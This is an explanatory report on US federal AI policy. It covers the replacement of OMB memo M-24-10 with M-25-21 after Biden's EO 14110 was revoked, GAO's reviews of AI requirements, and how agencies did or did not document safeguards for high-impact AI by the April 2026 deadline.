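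Three days later Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14179*, ordered a second review, this time only of actions taken under EO 14110. His advisers were to identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, and offer any available exemptions in the meantime. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo on buying AI.

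The 60 days ran out on March 24. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB's new director (Vought, 2025), rescinded and replaced M-24-10 on April 3, ten days late. The old memo had stayed in force for about ten weeks after Biden's order ended. The CFO Act agencies' AI strategies came due under it on March 28, and the new memo set a new deadline of September 30.

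### Which duties did not depend on Biden's order?

Congress had already required some of this work. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB must give agencies guidance on using AI and keep it up to date. GAO's 2025 survey of federal AI rules lists the next update as due by April 3, 2027, with more every two years until 2037. Vought cites the same act as the basis for the compliance plans, which agencies must renew every two years until 2036.

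The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directed OMB to require the inventories for five years from February 2023. That requirement will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress extends it. Trump's EO 13960, issued in December 2020 and still in force, also requires inventories.

The officers and boards have weaker legal protection. Young based them on EO 14110, and Vought later based them on EO 13960 and EO 14179. Vought cites no specific act of Congress for them or for the Chief AI Officer Council, so a later administration could probably abolish all three without asking Congress.

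The safeguards for risky AI fall somewhere in between. According to GAO's summary, the 2020 act directs OMB to identify best practices for addressing discrimination. That is much less than requiring a detailed list of mandatory steps, so OMB probably has a lot of freedom to loosen the safeguards.

### What did the new memo change?

| Subject | Biden's order and M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers | Every agency; at least grade 15 outside the CFO Act agencies | Every agency; at least grade 14 outside the CFO Act agencies |
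| Governance boards | CFO Act agencies; at least two meetings a year | CFO Act agencies; no minimum number of meetings |
| Chief AI Officer Council | OMB chairs; OSTP's director is vice chair | OMB chairs; OSTP is a member; closes after five years unless OMB extends it |
| Inventories | Yearly, plus totals for uses that agencies need not list individually | Yearly, without those totals |
| Compliance plans | Within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | The same, counted from the new memo |
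| AI strategies | CFO Act agencies, within a year | CFO Act agencies, within 180 days |
| Generative AI | Assess uses and set safeguards; no deadline | Develop a policy within 270 days |
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Vought kept the expertise requirement for existing officials who become Chief AI Officers, but shortened the list of their duties from 21 to 10. He dropped promoting equity and inclusion and added support for tracking AI spending. The boards must still include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but no longer need one for equity. Officials responsible for hiring or purchasing now need to attend only when relevant.

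The new high-impact category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and decisions about benefits. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) noted that he dropped some uses from the old list, such as copying a person's likeness without consent.

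The seven minimum practices for high-impact AI are close to those in M-24-10. An agency must still carry out the testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring that Young had required. It must also train the system's operators and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. An official must sign to accept the risk.

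The more important change is who can decide that the safeguards don't apply. Under Young's memo, only the Chief AI Officer could remove a use from the presumed list, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Vought's memo lets another official make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the decision and has to send it to OMB only on request, although a summary table at the end of the memo suggests more regular reporting.

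Vought also told agencies to let trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI use. He exempted pilot programs of limited scale and duration, provided the Chief AI Officer certifies them, the agency applies the safeguards where practicable, and people can opt out when possible.

Waivers work much as before. Young had already told agencies to publish a summary of their waivers, though Brookings described public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement.

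### Why did the administration change it, and how much continuity was there?

Trump's stated reasons in EO 14179 were to remove "barriers to American AI innovation" and to have AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In a White House press release about the new memos, OSTP's Lynne Parker said they would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a "widening gap" in federal AI adoption.

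The case for the change lacked detail. Neither the order nor the press release named a requirement in M-24-10 that had held an agency back. The release also gave no figures for the widening gap between agencies and the private sector. Agencies had reported roughly twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, though the private sector may have been moving even faster.

Brookings concluded that OMB had reinforced the earlier framework instead of dismantling it, and that agencies' spending on AI experts and oversight would stay worthwhile. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise said in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the administration had kept many of the earlier practices. They are right about the structure, but agencies now have more room to decide which uses need safeguards, and this mattered when the deadline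 arrived in 2026.

### What happened to the 13 items GAO had checked?

| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer Council | Continued | Vought told OMB to convene it within 90 days |
| White House AI Council | Probably ended | Trump revoked the order that created it |
| Guidance on agencies' use of AI | Replaced | M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 |
| Instructions for AI use case inventories | Continued | M-25-21 commits OMB to issuing them |
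| AI and Technology Talent Task Force | Unknown | Biden created it in the revoked order; M-25-21 does not mention it |
| Priority areas and types of talent | Unknown | OSTP and OMB had finished this task in 2023 |
| Recruitment plans | Unknown | M-25-21 encourages recruitment but does not mention the plans |
| Flexible hiring rules | Unknown | OPM granted direct-hire authority through 2028 but could end it sooner |
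| Appointments outside the normal competitive process | Unknown | OPM authorized them for work on EO 14110 |
| Pooled hiring action | Unknown | The order required only one |
| Guidance on pay incentives | Unknown | The incentives existed before the order |
| FedRAMP framework | Unknown | Biden had wanted it to apply until at least June 27, 2026 |
| Priority for modernization money | Unknown | Biden had suggested a period of at least one year |

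Trump's two orders and M-25-21 don't specify what should happen to the nine items marked unknown. The rescission could have affected OPM's direct-hire authority and its authorization of special appointments differently. Agencies can need AI specialists even without EO 14110, so they still had a reason to use direct hire. But GAO described the special appointments as a way to staff the work that Biden had ordered, and the rescission removed that reason for them.

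The evidence on whether the White House AI Council survived the rescission is indirect. GAO listed it in 2024 among seven bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI, but left it off its 2025 list of ten. The omission is weak evidence that the council ended, because the 2025 list also leaves out the Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB was required to convene, according to GAO's appendix.

Trump revoked the founding order of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on the same day he revoked EO 14110, and GAO's 2025 list dates that council's re-establishment to January 2025. The White House AI Council would presumably have needed a new founding document too, but GAO records none.

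It is also unclear how many of the more than 200 AI specialists hired by July 2024 still work for the government. The US Digital Service had helped recruit them, and Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service in a separate order on January 20, 2025. Young had asked each agency to name an AI talent lead who would track hiring and send the figures to OPM and OMB. Vought dropped this request, which would make a new count harder.

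### What has GAO checked since?

GAO published its survey of AI rules on September 9, 2025, exactly a year after its review of the 13 requirements. It found 94 current requirements that apply across the government or affect all of it, from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memos. OMB is responsible for 15 of them and OSTP for nine. GAO lists the requirements, who is responsible for them and their deadlines, but does not assess whether they have been met.

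Repeating the 2024 audit would have been difficult because it relied partly on interviews with OMB and OSTP officials. In 2025, officials at both offices declined to meet with GAO. OSTP sent written feedback, but OMB did not respond to GAO's request for comments on the draft.

GAO examined narrower questions in two 2026 reports. In March, it found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges an expert panel had identified. In April, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendations to start doing so.

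### Did agencies meet the April 2026 deadline?

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were applying the minimum practices to high-impact AI, or else stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies that month how they had complied. Some had finished, some had reclassified their AI uses, and several had posted nothing new.

The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most evidence of compliance. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage, where the requirements did not apply. The department filled in the fields itself, so they don't prove that the safeguards work.

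A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but according to NASA's inventory, the agency was still developing its monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department had met some of the requirements for two high-impact uses, but its inventory gave no information about how people could appeal. The Labor Department reported full compliance and listed just one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

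Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying high-impact AI uses. The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI records system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement.

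These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant such as Copilot is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights or safety. But relabeling a use frees the agency from testing it and offering appeals, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency did so to correct a mistake or to avoid those requirements.

Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses.

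The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. They may still have followed the safeguards, because Vought required agencies to document their compliance and be ready to report it to OMB, which they could do without publishing anything. But he also gave them a year to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that particular uses were not high-impact, or to state that they had none. A department that had posted nothing by the deadline would have failed to meet at least that requirement.

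The silence matters most at the Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The safeguards are meant for this kind of use. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because officials had known the deadline was coming.
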